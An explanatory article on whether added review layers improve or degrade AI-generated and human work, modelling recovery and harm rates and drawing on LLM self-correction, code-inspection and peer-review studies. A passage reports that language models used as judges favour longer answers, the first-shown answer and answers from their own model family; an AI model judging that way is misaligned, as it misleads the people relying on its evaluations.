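# Do successive layers of review improve or degrade AI-generated work?

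## What a review layer does and how its effect is measured

AI-generated reports, code and translations often pass through several reviewers before anyone relies on them. A review layer is one pass in which a person or a model examines finished work and may change it, ask for changes or block it. Organisations add layers because they expect each one to remove errors, and many do. But a reviewer can also make the work worse, so whether another layer helps has to be measured.

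Suppose a company wants a report on a market it may enter. A language model, which is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, writes a draft by making that prediction over and over. A second model criticises the draft, and the first model revises it. An analyst then edits the result, and her manager edits it again. The second model may catch a claim with no source, or it may object to a sound claim, which the first model then weakens. The analyst, who knows the trade, sees that one figure is two years old, but she may also change a figure that looked odd and was right. The manager knows what the board will ask and cuts everything else. If that includes the one condition on which the conclusion depends, the board won't know about it.

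In March 2026 Microsoft added part of this chain to Researcher, the tool in its office software that writes research reports, as a feature named Critique. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes one model that plans, searches and writes a draft, and another that checks the draft for weak sources, gaps and unsupported claims, then writes an improved version. According to Microsoft's help page, GPT writes the draft and Claude makes the second pass.

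### Kinds of layer, and how they connect

Despite its name, Critique is a direct edit, because the reviewer changes the work and passes it on. In comment and revise, the reviewer only criticises and the author makes the changes, so the author can reject a bad suggestion. A gate can only accept or reject the work. It cannot introduce new errors, but it can reject good work, and it repairs nothing unless somebody tries again after a rejection.

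Code review mixes these. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, the *pull request reviews* page lists three decisions a reviewer can make on a proposed change: comment, approve or request changes. Requesting changes sends the work back to its author. Administrators can also require approvals before a change goes in, which makes the review a gate. GitHub's *giving reviews* guide describes an in-between case, in which the reviewer writes out an exact change and the author applies it with a single click. The author still formally decides, but in practice this protects the work only if the author reads the change carefully before applying it.

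Reviewers can work in series, where each sees the previous reviewer's version, or in parallel, where all see the same draft and somebody combines the results. The market report's reviewers work in series. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used parallel review to repair Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing language models. Two expert teams independently proposed a correction for each faulty but repairable question, and in-house experts then chose one proposal or built a version from both.

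Whether reviewers work in sequence or on the same draft affects how their error counts can be interpreted. If a manager finds two errors after an analyst has found ten, the manager may have been careless, or there may have been only two left. Two reviewers of the same draft can at least be compared with each other. The section on arranging reviewers covers which arrangement produces better work.

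### Why counting corrections misleads

The number of changes a reviewer makes depends partly on the reviewer, so more changes don't necessarily mean a more useful review. In *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), several models looked for remaining errors in the same 4,031 English-to-German translations, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already corrected once. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 5.1% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 31.8%, the most of any model, even though it had made the corrections itself. The paper attributes the spread to stronger models noticing small faults that others miss. That may well be right, but stronger models may also just apply a stricter standard, and the flag rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

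Reviewers also introduce errors. *Empirical studies of revision* (Mossop, 2007), a survey of research on translators who revise other people's translations, describes an experiment by Brunette, Gagnon and Hine with professional translators. When those working from English into French revised without comparing the translation to the original, they corrected 81 errors and introduced 89. Counting only the corrections would have missed that the texts ended up with eight more errors than before.

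Models that repair exam questions show a similar pattern. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) cites a test by Balepur and colleagues in which three models rewrote multiple-choice questions after receiving a list of the questions' flaws. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, depending on the model, but the checking tool found new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten questions. The net effect looks positive, but counting only the repairs would have overstated it considerably.

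Then there are changes that correct nothing. Peter Arthern, who ran the English translation service of the Council of the European Communities, had a way of charging for these in the 1980s. As Mossop recounts, Arthern took 200 decisions by each reviser and computed

S = X + F/2 + U/3

where X is the number of substantive errors that the reviser left or introduced, F the number of formal errors left (those that do not distort the meaning) and U the number of unnecessary changes. A low score is good, and corrections earn nothing. This is a better measure than a tally of edits, but X puts an error the reviser missed together with an error the reviser created. For deciding whether to add a layer, those two have to be kept apart: without the layer the missed error would be there anyway, and the created one would not.

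### The four outcomes

One way to measure a review layer's effect is to divide the work into items that can be right or wrong, such as the claims in a report or the answers in a test. Each item then has one of four outcomes after review: it stays right, changes from right to wrong, changes from wrong to right, or stays wrong. Two rates summarise the layer's effect.

- The recovery rate is the share of wrong items that the layer makes right.
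- The harm rate is the share of right items that the layer makes wrong.

Suppose a report makes 100 claims, and 80 of them are right. A reviewer fixes 6 of the wrong ones and makes 4 of the right ones wrong.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total after | 82 | 18 | 100 |

That is ten changes for a gain of two. The recovery rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and the harm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the relation between these quantities:

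change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

In this example, the net change in accuracy is 0.20 × 0.30 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.02. Because a reviewer can fix only the wrong items but can spoil any of the right ones, the same reviewer can make a more accurate draft worse. Given a draft with 90 right claims and 10 wrong ones, a reviewer with the same two rates would on average fix 3 and spoil 4.5, a small loss.

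Zhang measured this on language models that revised their own answers. Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, then reconsidered. It fixed 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 right ones, so accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the same with school mathematics problems and gained 25.5 points, with 381 answers fixed and 44 spoiled. The recovery rate was 35.0% in both cases. The harm rate was in fact much higher for the model that gained, 19.1% against 5.4%. What differed was the starting point: the small model had only about 17% of its answers right, so it had little to lose. (Some of its gain may be a matter of format, since Zhang counts an answer that the scoring program cannot read as wrong.)

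These rates predate 2026. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang and colleagues (2024) split self-correction into the share of right answers a model keeps, which is one minus the harm rate, and the share of wrong answers it corrects. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends both measures to repeated rounds, which the next section covers.

This accounting gives every item equal weight, but in real work some items usually matter more than others. Spoiling one figure in the market report's conclusion may do more harm than repairing six footnotes does good. Zhang includes a weight on harm to account for this, but sets it to one in the experiments. With a weight of two, the reviewer in the table scores 6 − 8 = −2, meaning the review made the report worse overall.

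### What a sound test needs

Testing a review layer requires scoring the work before and after the layer by the same standard. Testing a chain of layers also requires scoring every version in between. If a draft scores 80, the analyst's version 88 and the manager's 84, comparing only the draft and the final version shows a gain of four points but misses the four-point drop after the manager's review. The graders should not know which version they are reading, because people who expect a revised text to be better may give it a higher score. The test also needs a comparison with work that gets no further review, since work can improve for other reasons.

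A randomised trial at the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica* shows how much that comparison matters. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned manuscripts to the journal's usual two clinical reviewers or to those two plus a statistician. The trial also tested reviewer checklists, which made no significant difference to overall quality. The reviewers commented on the same manuscript in parallel, and the authors then revised it. Two graders scored 115 manuscripts before review and after revision on a 36-item scale from 36 to 180 points.

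Quality rose by 9.1 and 11.3 points in the two groups with a statistician, and by 4.5 and 4.7 points in the two without one. The raw gains with a statistician therefore overstate the effect of adding one, which the trial estimated at 5.5 points, roughly half of those gains.

The graders in this trial did not know which manuscripts had gone to a statistician, but they knew which version was the original and which was the revision. Any tendency to mark revisions generously would inflate the gains in all the groups, so the difference between groups is more reliable than the gains themselves. The trial also had no group without review, so it measured the effect of adding one reviewer to two others.

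When a language model reviews its own answer, the revised answer should be compared with a fresh attempt, because a model's answers vary from run to run and some wrong answers will turn right by chance. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison, and on multiple-choice mathematics questions none of five models did significantly better by revising than by answering again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had called for a tougher comparison, with methods that draw several answers from the model and keep the most common one.

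Microsoft's own test of Critique meets some of these requirements. According to gauravanand, the company ran Researcher with and without the second model on 100 research tasks, five times each, and had the same judge score both versions. Adding the second model raised the score for factual accuracy by 2.58 points and the score for breadth and depth by 3.33. This is decent evidence for one added layer, but the test compares only the finished reports of two systems, so it measures the net gain and not the harm rate. The judge was also a language model, which is another limitation.

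### What each yardstick misses

The easiest way to measure the effect of review is to compare the work with an answer key, but keys contain mistakes. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report of an Arabic language model, cites one estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels across ten standard test sets are wrong and another that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, contain errors. Zhai and colleagues found far more problems in Humanity's Last Exam. They passed only 668 of its 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. When the work and the key share a mistake, a reviewer who corrects it is counted as doing harm. Measured harm rates are often only a few per cent, about the same as the error rate of an ordinary key, so part of the measured harm may come from errors in the key.

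For code, the usual measure is a set of automatic tests, which miss whatever nobody thought to test. In SWE-Bench, for instance, models try to fix real software bugs, and tests check the results. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites UTBoost, a project that added tests and found wrong fixes that SWE-Bench had accepted. If a reviewer breaks a function that the tests don't cover, the results won't show the damage.

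Expert grades can cover clarity, emphasis and fitness for purpose, which an answer key cannot measure. They also reflect the expert's taste, so a grader who shares the reviewer's taste will see improvement where another sees only different wording. Mossop therefore recommends having a panel grade each text. Panels are expensive, which is one reason many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares pieces of work.

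Models used as judges have biases. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of twelve models with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people 68.8% of the time, while answering "tie" every time would have scored 47.7%. Judges favoured the answer in first position, and ten of the twelve chose longer answers more often than people did. Most also favoured answers from their own model family. The length bias is a particular concern here because reviewers who fill gaps tend to make a text longer. If Critique lengthened Microsoft's reports, some of the measured gain may come from the judge's bias towards longer answers.

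Hiding which version is which matters for model judges as well as human ones, because cues of this sort can still influence newer models. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gave four documents to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon and changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Scores typically shifted by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but Claude's average score for one document differed by 0.85 points between filenames.

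### A second look and new facts

A reviewer may improve a report by thinking harder about its contents or by bringing in outside evidence. Outside evidence is information that the draft's author did not have or use, such as a test result, a source document or news of a planned promotion. Studies of language models have often failed to distinguish between the two. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did so in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found that correction works well where reliable outside feedback exists, but that no earlier work had shown prompted models successfully correcting their work on general tasks using only their own feedback.

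A second look can help even without new information, at least for people. In an experiment by Tao and colleagues, revisers saw only the question and an earlier answer. Non-expert human annotators who revised their own answers this way went from 83% to 88% correct on the mathematics questions.

Facts that arrive between the draft and the review can make the review seem more useful than it was. If a model writes a draft on Tuesday, new sales figures come out on Wednesday, and an analyst edits the draft on Thursday, the analyst's version will probably be better, but a before-and-after comparison will attribute any improvement from the new figures to the editing. To measure what the analyst added, an evaluator can give the model the new figures, have it write a second draft, and compare the analyst's version with that draft.

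## When repeated review raises quality, levels off or lowers it

The recovery rate and the harm rate describe a single pass, but they are enough to work out what happens over many. Suppose a share q of the items in a draft is right, and a reviewer has recovery rate r and harm rate h. After the pass, the right items are those that were right and survived, q(1 − h), plus those that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − q)r. So

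next q = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)r

If a second reviewer with the same two rates reviews the new version, the formula applies again with the new q, and so on for each later reviewer.

### Where the passes lead

Quality stops changing when a pass spoils as many items as it fixes, which happens when qh = (1 − q)r. Solving for q gives the settling level, the quality towards which repeated passes by the same kind of reviewer move the work:

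settling level = r / (r + h)

Subtracting the settling level from both sides of the first formula gives the speed:

next gap = (1 − h − r) × gap now

where the gap is the distance between the work's quality and the settling level.

The reviewer in the previous section's table corrected 30% of the wrong claims and made 5% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, the settling level is 0.30 / 0.35, or 0.857, and each pass leaves 65% of the gap to that level. This section's table shows a weak and a strong draft going through five such passes.

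| Passes | Weak draft | Strong draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 0.787 | 0.883 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.874 |
| 5 | 0.827 | 0.868 |

The first review pass raises the weak draft's score by nine points, and the fifth raises it by less than two. Each pass makes the strong draft worse unless someone compares the versions and keeps the older one.

The settling level depends only on the ratio of r to h, and the speed of reaching it depends on their sum. A cautious reviewer who fixes 3% of the wrong items and spoils 0.5% of the right ones also settles at 0.857, but needs about 20 passes to close half the gap, while the reviewer in the table needs fewer than two. A small effect from one pass is therefore weak evidence of where many passes would lead. If r and h add up to 1, a single pass reaches the settling level, because the result is equally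 likely to be right whether the draft was right or wrong, as if the reviewer had ignored the draft and started again.

### Good drafts need gentler reviewers

A pass helps only if the draft starts below the reviewer's settling level. Put in terms of harm, the break-even point is

h = r(1 − q) / q

A reviewer who corrects 30% of the errors in a draft that is 60% right improves its accuracy only if the reviewer makes fewer than 20% of the correct items wrong. For a draft that is 95% right, that limit falls to about 1.6%.

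*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) restates the same condition in terms of how much recovery is needed to offset a given amount of harm. The recovery rate must be at least 3 times the harm rate when 75% of the work is right, and 19 times when 95% is right. A reviewer who spoils more than one in 19 of the right items can't improve a draft that is 95% right, even by fixing every error in it.

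The two Llama models from the previous section fit this condition. Calculated from Zhang's counts, the small model's settling level is 65%, far above its starting accuracy of 17%. The large model's is 87%, just below its starting accuracy of 89%.

The effect of initial accuracy also shows up within a single test. In a trial in *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five language models revised their own answers. They changed 342 answers from right to wrong and 233 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on the easy questions, 1.8% on the medium ones and 1.1% on the hard ones, the order one would expect if the first answers were more often right on the easier questions.

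*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) derives the same settling level but draws a more hopeful conclusion, that enough rounds will lead to mostly correct answers as long as a model fixes errors at a higher rate (r) than it creates them (h). This is true in the sense that r / (r + h) is above one half whenever r is larger than h, but that level can still be lower than the accuracy of a good first draft. The reviewer in the table fixes errors at six times the rate it creates them, and it still degrades work that starts at 95%.

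### Two reviewers in either order

Real review chains usually combine different reviewers, so their order matters. Suppose 70% of the items in a draft are right. Reviewer A fixes 60% of the wrong items and spoils 5% of the right ones, while reviewer B fixes 20% and spoils 10%.

Reviewer A alone brings quality to 0.845. If reviewer B then reviews A's version, quality drops to 0.792. If B goes first, quality falls to 0.690, and A then raises it to 0.842. So B lowers quality in either position, but A can repair most of the loss when A reviews last.

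A's settling level is 0.923 and B's is 0.667, which is below the quality of the original draft. B would be useful on a worse draft. If the draft starts out 30% right, B followed by A reaches 0.744, compared with 0.705 for A alone.

The two orders differ by 0.05 whatever the quality of the draft, because the difference works out as

(rA + hA) × (rB + hB) × (A's settling level − B's settling level)

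By this calculation, the reviewer with the higher settling level should go last. In the market report's chain, the manager goes last because of seniority, which doesn't guarantee a high settling level. The calculation assumes that each reviewer's rates are the same in either position, but they may not be. B might change less in a version that A has already cleaned up.

### Counting errors in a long document

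Reviewers of a long report don't usually count the statements that are right. They count errors, and there is a version of the formula for that. If d is the share of errors that a pass finds and fixes, and i is the number of errors it introduces, then

next errors = (1 − d) × errors now + i

If a document starts with 20 errors, and each review fixes half the errors and introduces 2 new ones, the count falls to 12, then 8, 6 and 5, and approaches i / d = 2 / 0.5 = 4. On average, such a review doesn't reduce the number of errors in a document that has 4, and it adds 2 to a flawless one.

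Treating i as a fixed number is reasonable when nearly everything in the document is right, because the number of right statements then hardly changes between passes. The harm rate has to be small for review to improve a long document. If the document contains 2,000 statements, introducing 2 errors means a harm rate of about 0.1%. At 5%, the reviewer would spoil 99 statements while fixing 10. A test on a hundred exam answers could not reliably detect a harm rate of 0.1%, but over a long document that rate determines where the number of errors levels off.

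How many errors a reviewer introduces probably also depends on how much they rewrite. A reviewer who changes only doubtful sentences has fewer chances to make a good one worse than one who rephrases every paragraph, so d and i may well rise together.

### How well language models fit the formula

The most direct test is *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Zhe Yang and colleagues, August 2025), which derives the same recurrence for language models that revise their own answers. Its "confidence level" is 1 − h and its "critique score" is r.

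The team tested eight models on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, following instructions and general questions. Each model answered a question, then answered it again with its previous answer in view, for five rounds. The team calculated an accuracy curve from the starting accuracy and the two rates in a single round, then plotted it beside the measured curve. The two curves are close, and accuracy approaches the calculated settling level without passing it. However, the team judged this by comparing plots, and ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset because running them all was too expensive.

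A second experiment is more telling. The team gave Llama3-8B sets of first answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right, and let it revise them. Accuracy converged to the same value from every starting point. Even the perfect set got worse until it was no better than the others. (The paper calls the settling level an "upper bound", which fits only work that starts below it.)

The wording of the request also matters. When the team asked "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B changed more right answers to wrong ones on school mathematics problems. This lowered its settling level below its starting accuracy, so its accuracy fell towards that level. The team also simulated a perfect checker that protected every right answer. This set h to zero and the settling level to 100%, and accuracy rose towards it.

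These were old models. Besides Llama3-8B, they included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and several small open models. Even if the formula applies to current systems, the rates won't. The section on language models revising answers gives newer rates.

*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same formula and does report how closely it fits. For a small reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem before it answers), the calculated settling level differed from the actual one by an average of 2.88 percentage points across five sets of mathematics problems. The error was 0.1 points or less on three of the sets, which implies an average of about seven points on the other two. Two of the five sets contain only 30 problems each, so chance could explain some of the error, but an error of seven points can easily turn a predicted gain into a loss.

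### The rates belong to a setting

The formula holds only if r and h stay the same from one pass to the next. Yang's team showed that they do for Llama3-8B, but did not show this for the other seven models.

The first round of revision does not always predict how much the next will help. *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against checklists, tested DeepSeek-R1 over several rounds. In the first round, 1.4% of all answers went from wrong to right, or 2.6% of the wrong ones. In the second, 8.1% did, or 14.5% of the wrong ones.

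Rates also change with the difficulty of the work. Reitich measured them by having Mistral, a language model, re-solve arithmetic problems after seeing a worked solution to each by another model, Llama 3.2. The problems had one to five levels of nested operations. Rates averaged over all five levels predicted Mistral's accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 points when the mix of levels was the same. When the new problems all came from one level, the predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points, which fell to 3.8 with separate rates for each level. A company that measures its reviewers on routine reports could similarly mispredict how well they will do on a harder batch.

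The same two models can produce opposite results, depending on which one receives the other's solutions. Mistral's accuracy on 500 of these problems rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after Reitich gave it Llama's solutions. When Reitich instead gave Mistral's solutions to Llama, Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. The harm rate was 5.8% in the first case and 27.2% in the second.

Extra material can also increase the harm from revision. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs, all of which already passed their tests, and broke 28. When it also received supporting material written by Mistral, it broke 100. The experiment used only working programs, so it can't show whether the same material would have helped repair broken ones.

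The accounting for a single pass is still exact by definition. But the level at which quality settles depends on the reviewer, the kind of work being done and the information available, so projecting it several passes ahead requires guessing how stable those conditions are.

### Easy errors go first

A reviewer catches the easy errors first and leaves a harder set for the next pass, so the most damaging assumption is probably that all errors are equally easy to fix.

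Suppose that 10 of the 20 errors in the earlier document are easy and 10 are hard, and that a pass has a 90% chance of fixing each easy error and a 10% chance of fixing each hard one. The first pass still fixes 10 errors on average, 9 easy and 1 hard. Suppose it also introduces one new error of each kind.

| Passes | Errors if all are alike | Errors if half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
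| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 11.1 |

After one pass the two documents look identical. Then the first continues to improve towards 4 errors, while the second stays at 11 because the reviewer now introduces hard errors as fast as it removes them. If both new errors were easy, the second document's count would keep falling, but slowly, from 12 to 10.4, 9.5 and then 8.8. In either case, measuring one pass and applying the formula would greatly overestimate how much the second document improves.

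In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) found that language models fixed some kinds of programming error much more often than others. They gave four models up to ten attempts at each of 32 problems that language models often failed. After each failure, the model received the error message or the failed test, so it had outside evidence. The models fixed 88% of errors that kept a program from compiling, and therefore from running at all, though there were only 17 of these. They fixed about 35% of wrong outputs and about 20% of programs that ran too slowly. These figures are generous because the study counted an error as fixed if the next attempt merely passed more tests.

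The slow programs show how a hard error can persist through revision. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 submitted ten versions, and all ten exceeded the time limit. Nine of them passed 99.56% of the tests. A fix required a different algorithm, but the model kept adjusting the one it had.

More recent models show the same split. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repairing their own programs, found that 53% of the total improvement came with the first repair attempt. This is consistent with the formula, which also puts the largest gain first. But a failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another of the model's first tries at the same task had passed. Recovery depended mainly on whether the model was capable of solving the task. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts.

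Review may correct a smaller share of errors as drafts improve, because the errors that remain in a good draft tend to be hard ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found some evidence for this in three older models on 500 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 got 66% right at first and corrected 26.8% of its errors when asked to check them. DeepSeek's chat model got 94% right and corrected only 16.7% of its errors.

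The difference grew over further rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its errors within three rounds, a little more than the 61% expected if its correction rate had stayed constant. DeepSeek corrected 20.0%, compared with an expected 42%. This comparison is rough because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and the three-round procedure differed slightly from the single check. Li attributes the difference to stronger models making "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make arithmetic mistakes. But the evidence for this is weak because the models themselves sorted the errors into types.

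A reviewer may be unable to detect some errors. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyzes this case in loops where one model checks another's output and the results feed back into training. The number of detectable errors falls by a fixed share each round and eventually reaches zero, but the undetectable ones remain, so the total never falls below their number. Similarly, if five reviewers of a document all lack the knowledge to see that a figure is wrong, the fifth won't catch it any more than the first did. Someone with different knowledge or a source to check against might find it at once.

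### Memory of earlier rounds

The formula also assumes that only the current version matters. Yang's team built this into the experiment by showing the model only its latest answer. Most real chains keep more history, so a reviewer can often see earlier comments, rejected changes and old drafts.

In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, giving the models the full record of their attempts left the recovery rate about the same overall and lowered it by 7.5 points on one of the harder sets of problems, even though such a record should stop a reviewer from repeating a failed fix. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) gave language models accurate and complete feedback on writing tasks that a program could check. Changing how much history the models kept could alter their individual revisions substantially, but the share of texts that finally met all the requirements improved much less.

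Reitich used a short chain to test whether an answer's history affects how well a later reviewer handles it. Mistral answered a problem, then answered it again after seeing Llama's solution. A third model, Qwen 2.5, then checked the result and replaced it if it looked wrong. If Qwen's success depends only on whether the answer it receives is right, combining the rates of the two steps should give the rates for the whole chain.

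Within each sample of 600 problems, this worked fairly well. The combined rates differed from the directly measured rates by an average of 0.02 to 0.06, and by 0.13 at most. Predictions for a new sample were worse when they used one set of rates for every type of problem. On pairs of linear equations, for instance, final accuracy was 12.1 points below the prediction. Using separate rates for each type reduced that error to 1.7 points. In this chain, at least, mixing problem types caused larger errors than ignoring the history.

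### Work that is partly right

Finally, the formula scores work only as right or wrong. Wang and colleagues call this a deliberate simplification, and it is sensible for exam answers, but it hides progress in longer work. One of the programs in Zhang and Kothari's study passed 98.3% of its tests at the first attempt, 99.1% at the second and all of them at the third. Right-or-wrong scoring would show no improvement at the second attempt, even though it fixed one fault and exposed the next.

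Grading each version only as right or wrong can also hide decline. Suppose the draft of the market report says that sales will probably rise by 8% if the tariff falls. One reviewer cuts "probably" to make the sentence firmer, and the next cuts the condition to make it shorter. A right-or-wrong grader might pass the first edit and fail the second, and so record only one of the two harmful changes. Grading the strength of the claim after each edit would catch the damage one edit earlier.

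## How many errors each further reviewer catches in code and manuscripts

A reviewer usually has to notice an error before anyone can fix it, so the share of errors that a review layer finds limits its recovery rate. Suppose each reviewer finds a share p of the defects in a piece of work, and what one reviewer finds has no bearing on what the next one finds. One reviewer then misses a share 1 − p, a second misses the same share of what is left, and so on:

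share missed by n reviewers = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.4, the first reviewer finds 40 of 100 defects, the second adds 24, the third 14 and the fourth 9, which leaves 13 undetected.

The formula holds when reviewers read the same draft in parallel and pool their lists of defects. It also holds when they review in series, as long as whoever fixes the defects between passes adds no new ones.

### Defects that everyone misses

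Reviewers are rarely independent in this sense, because some defects are hard for everybody to see. The table below compares three documents. In each, a single reviewer finds 40% of the defects on average. In the first document, a reviewer has a 40% chance of finding each defect. In the second, the chance is 70% for half of the defects and 10% for the other half. In the third, it is 80% for half of the defects and zero for the other half, which this kind of reviewer can't see.

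| Reviewers | Missed if all defects are alike | Missed if half are hard to see | Missed if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% | 52% |
| 3 | 22% | 38% | 50% |
| 4 | 13% | 33% | 50% |

As in the previous section's example of easy and hard errors, the documents look alike after one reviewer.

The curve flattens in this way when the same defects are hard for the whole pool of reviewers to find, not when reviewers differ in skill. If all defects are equally visible, a team of n reviewers drawn at random from a large pool of mixed skill still misses (1 − average p)ⁿ of them on average, where p is a reviewer's chance of catching a given defect.

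Blind spots can also mislead people who try to estimate how many defects remain. One method, capture-recapture, estimates the total by multiplying the numbers of defects that two reviewers found and dividing by the number that both found. If there are 100 equally visible defects, and each reviewer finds 40 and both find 16 of the same ones, the estimate is 40 × 40 / 16 = 100, which is correct. If half the defects are invisible to both reviewers and each still finds 40, both find 32 of the same ones, and the estimate is 50. The reviewers have found 48 different defects, so they would conclude that 2 remain when there are 52.

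### Two code reviewers did as well as four

The best controlled evidence on the number of reviewers comes from software inspection, in which programmers read a colleague's code and then meet to list its defects. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) report an 18-month experiment at Lucent Technologies, on a project building a compiler for telephone switching software. They randomly assigned each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, to a team of one, two or four reviewers drawn at random from 11 experienced developers. Some code went to two separate teams, and in some of those cases the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began.

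Across 88 inspections, pairs of reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Adding a second, separate pair did not clearly increase the number found. Two people working as separate one-person teams found more than one person alone and about as many as a pair working together.

At p = 0.4, the formula predicts that two independent reviewers would find 64% of the defects and four would find 87%. In the typical inspection, no two reviewers found the same defect, so shared blind spots seem unlikely to explain the missing gain. Reviewers also didn't seem to rely on their colleagues (a problem discussed in a later section), since each found about as many defects in a team of four as in a pair.

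Porter and colleagues suspect that team meetings reduced the benefit of extra reviewers. Teams of four dismissed a larger share of the issues their members had brought, possibly including real defects, and their discussions turned up no more new ones than discussions in pairs did. If so, the extra reviewers did find more defects, but the teams discarded some of them.

Chance is another possible explanation. The median inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines, so a typical piece of code yielded three or four. With so few, two reviewers can easily find no defects in common, and chance variation among the 13 four-person and 26 two-person inspections can hide a real gain from two extra reviewers. The researchers also never knew how many defects the code contained. They tried to estimate the total by capture-recapture but gave up because the reviewers' lists overlapped too little. Instead,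 they compared defects found per thousand lines, which depends on the quality of the code as well as the reviewers' skill. The result is decent evidence that a third and fourth reviewer added little in this setting, but it doesn't rule out some gain.

Only the nine inspections with a repair between the two teams' reviews form a real chain. They found no more defects than two-team inspections without a repair. The researchers stopped these inspections early because of the delays.

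Of the issues that the experiment's teams listed at their meetings, 18% were true defects, 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% led to no change. Adding reviewers therefore adds comments of every kind, and an author who acts on all of them makes several changes for each defect fixed.

Other evidence on team size is weaker. Porter and colleagues cite an uncontrolled comparison by Buck in which teams of three, four and five did equally well. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, found universal agreement that inspection works but uncertainty about whether it is worth its cost. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite research that links reviewer participation and expertise to the quality of software after release. This fits the Lucent result, where the second reviewer did help. But the link doesn't show whether the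 number of reviewers mattered, because it could also reflect who they were or how much the team cared about quality.

### What peer reviewers find in manuscripts

Researchers who plant errors in a text know how many there are to find. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so p, the average share of major errors a reviewer found, was between 0.29 and 0.33.

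At the lower rate, the formula predicts that two independent reviewers would find 4.4 of the nine errors and three would find 5.7. Those figures are probably too high, because some errors were much easier to see than others. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the study assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with under 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context, and a third reviewer with the same habits would tend to miss them too.

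Reviewers who did not reject a paper had found fewer of its errors than those who did, although every copy contained the same nine. When review serves as a gate, a vote to accept may therefore mean only that the reviewer missed the problems.

Training hardly changed these numbers when Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. It also concludes that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how complete the papers are.

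A structured tool did better in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. The study recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a clinical trial. Each took a short online course, then assessed one manuscript with a tool built around standard reporting guidelines. On average, they correctly judged whether the reporting was adequate on 6.39 of nine points, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. The test favoured the tool because it scored the kind of item that the guidelines list, and ordinary reviewers may have noticed gaps they didn't think worth mentioning.

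This fits the Spanish trial described earlier, in which manuscripts improved more when a statistician joined two clinical reviewers. A reviewer with different training can see defects that the others find hard to spot, which moves the results from the table's third column back toward the first. But checklists made no significant difference in the same trial, so a checklist may not help much unless reviewers have to work through it.

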